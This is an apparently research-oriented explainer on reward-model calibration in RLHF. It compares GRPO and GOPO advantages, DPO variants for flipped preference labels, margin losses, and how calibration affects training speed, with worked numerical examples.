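Best-of-n selection keeps the output with the highest score, so temperature scaling can't change the choice.

This isn't always true if the selection averages pairwise probabilities. Suppose one output beats two stored answers with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.45, and another beats them with probabilities of 0.70 and 0.68. The first output wins narrowly, with an average of 0.70 against 0.69. If we double all the log-odds, the averages become 0.70 and 0.83, and the second output wins.

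Some training methods also remove the scale of the rewards. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) trains a policy on the same kind of advantage used for the reasoning judges, which is an output's reward minus its group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Multiplying all the rewards for a prompt by the same factor therefore has no effect, even if the factor differs between prompts. This cancels a reward model's overconfidence on a whole topic, but not exaggeration that affects only some of the outputs in a group.

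The drawback is that training no longer distinguishes large preferences from small ones. Scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 lead to the same updates as scores of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, even though the order of the second group may be mostly noise.

Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, go further and use only the ranks. If G outputs are ranked from 1 (best) to G (worst), each gets an advantage of

advantage = 2 − 4 · (rank − 1) / (G − 1)

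Here is an example with four outputs:

| Score | GRPO advantage | GOPO advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 1.73 | 2.00 |
| 1.1 | −0.52 | 0.67 |
| 1.0 | −0.58 | −0.67 |
| 0.9 | −0.63 | −2.00 |

GRPO treats the last three outputs as almost equally poor. GOPO encourages one of them and strongly discourages another, although their scores differ by only 0.2. This helps if the reward model's ranking is reliable but the sizes of its score gaps are not, but hurts if those gaps reflect real differences in quality.

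Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on summaries, chat and instruction following, with eight outputs per prompt. GOPO reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps on summaries and chat. GPT-5 then compared the two policies after the same number of training steps. For the 8-billion-parameter model, GOPO won 52–61% of comparisons on summaries and 46–59% on chat.

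GOPO's gain may have come from larger updates rather than from ignoring poorly calibrated sizes. With eight outputs, the average squared advantage is 1.71 under GOPO and 1 under GRPO, so GOPO's updates are typically about 31% larger. Its policy also moves away from the starting model faster, as Choi and colleagues acknowledge. A fairer test would give GRPO larger updates too, or compare the policies at the same KL divergence. At the step where GOPO matched GRPO's best reward, its policy won only 50% to 53% of comparisons with GRPO's final policy, which suggests that GOPO mainly made training faster.

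### Noisy labels

A comparator can also be miscalibrated because its training labels are wrong. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, assume that raters have a true preference probability p and that distraction or tampering then flips the recorded choice with probability ε. The data then follow

recorded probability = (1 − ε) p + ε (1 − p)

If ε is 0.1, a true probability of 0.75 becomes 0.70 and a true probability of 0.9 becomes 0.82. The log-odds shrink by 23% in the first case and by 31% in the second, so a single temperature can't correct both.

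Xu and colleagues compare several versions of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). Here q is the probability that the policy's implicit rewards give to the recorded winner. Each method multiplies its update by a different weight. The last column shows where q for the better output settles with many labels, a true probability of 0.75 and 10% of the labels flipped:

| Method | Weight of the update | Settles at |
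|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 − q | 0.70 |
| cDPO | 1 − q − ε | 0.66 |
| rDPO | 1 − q + ε / (1 − 2ε) | 0.75 |
| FA-DPO | (1 − q) · (1 − 2ε)q / ( (1 − 2ε)q + ε ) | 0.75 |

Noise already pulls the probability towards 1/2, and cDPO pulls it further. cDPO can still be useful when each pair has only one label, because it settles at 0.9 where DPO would keep raising the probability. With many labels, rDPO recovers the true probability, but it requires the flip rate and assumes the rate is the same for every pair.

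FA-DPO, the method that Xu and colleagues propose, estimates a separate ε for each pair from the lengths of the two outputs, their probabilities under the policy and the policy's implicit rewards. When the policy strongly favors the recorded loser, the update shrinks. For instance, if q and ε are both 0.1, the weight is 0.40 instead of DPO's 0.90. If the estimated ε is above 0.5, the method treats the recorded loser as the winner.

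It's impossible to tell mistakes from real disagreement using pooled labels, so FA-DPO depends on its assumptions about which pairs cause mistakes. If those assumptions are wrong, it may treat a minority's preferences as errors and remove them.

Xu and colleagues cite a finding by Gao, Alon and Metzler that a 10% increase in flipped labels can lower the win rate by 30%. This finding doesn't isolate the effect of miscalibration, because flipped labels can make a comparator choose the wrong output as well as give the wrong probability.

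### Margins between winners and losers

*Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) objects that the standard Bradley–Terry loss treats all pairs alike, however much their outputs differ in quality. A common remedy is to require the winner's score to exceed the loser's by a margin m:

loss = −ln σ( r(x, winner) − r(x, loser) − m )

Training with a margin makes the scores overconfident if we read them as ordinary Bradley–Terry scores. Suppose A wins 75% of many comparisons with B. Without a margin, the score gap between them settles at 1.10, which gives A a 0.75 probability of winning. With a margin of 1 applied whichever output wins, the gap settles at 1.78 and the probability rises to 0.86. A developer who trains with margins should recalibrate the scores before using them as log-odds.

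*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) sets a different margin for each pair based on which of two preferences is stronger. If the preference for A over B is stronger than the preference for C over D, the current gap between C and D becomes the margin for A and B. Training treats that margin as fixed, since otherwise it could lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. The method also caps the margins, because otherwise the loss could explode.

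They combined this with DPO and trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, whose scores come from language models. They used those scores to determine which preferences were stronger, and tried two ways of choosing which preferences to compare:

- Giving every preference equal representation produced the highest accuracy on test pairs, about 8 percentage points above the nearest baseline.
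- Choosing preferences at random produced gaps that correlated best with the differences in the original scores. It also produced the best policy, measured by win rate.

The more accurate model was therefore not the better policy. This fits the idea that the sizes of preferences matter, but random choice also made strong preferences appear more often in training, which could have improved the policy by itself. The correlation also doesn't measure calibration, since doubling every gap would leave it unchanged. When a language model judged which preferences were stronger, the researchers tested only the random version, which improved the win rate but not the accuracy.

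### Separating calibration from reward scale

Changing a comparator's calibration usually changes the speed of training too. Consider a policy that chooses between A and B. The gradient of its average reward, taken with respect to the number that the network computes for A, is

π(A) · π(B) · (reward gap)

If both outputs are equally likely, a log-odds gap of 1.10 gives an initial push of 0.27, and the overconfident gap of 2.20 gives 0.55. Correcting the comparator with T = 2 therefore halves the initial push. Accuracy alone doesn't guarantee fast training. A comparator that gives the better output a probability of 0.51 in every pair always picks correctly, but its log-odds gap is only 0.04 and the initial push only 0.01. The reward variance is then small, so the policy has little to learn from.

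Passing the log-odds through a sigmoid, as ByteDance's Pairwise-RL does, limits the reward, and overconfidence makes it level off sooner. Suppose an overconfident comparator doubles the true log-odds. For an evenly matched answer, this doubles the reward for a small improvement. For an answer that already wins 90% of the time, it cuts the reward for a small improvement by almost three quarters, from 0.09 to 0.024 per unit of true log-odds. An overconfident comparator could therefore stop rewarding improvements that people would still notice.

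The experiments with policies don't isolate calibration from these other effects. Pairwise-RL also had a more accurate comparator, and the soft labels that helped in *Constitutional AI* also produce smaller score gaps than hard labels. When Zhang and Ranganath used the true preference probabilities, accuracy and calibration improved together, but even that didn't reliably help.

Thies and colleagues leave the effect of calibration on fine-tuning to future work. One test would be to take a well-calibrated reward model and make it overconfident on some topics and underconfident on others, without changing which output wins or the average size of the score gaps. The distortion should vary by topic because, with a log-odds reward, scaling up all the log-odds by the same factor only changes the effective β. Researchers could then train one policy on the original scores and another on the distorted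 ones, using a method that doesn't normalise rewards within each group. If people compared the two policies' outputs topic by topic at the same KL divergence, any consistent difference would be evidence that calibration itself matters.
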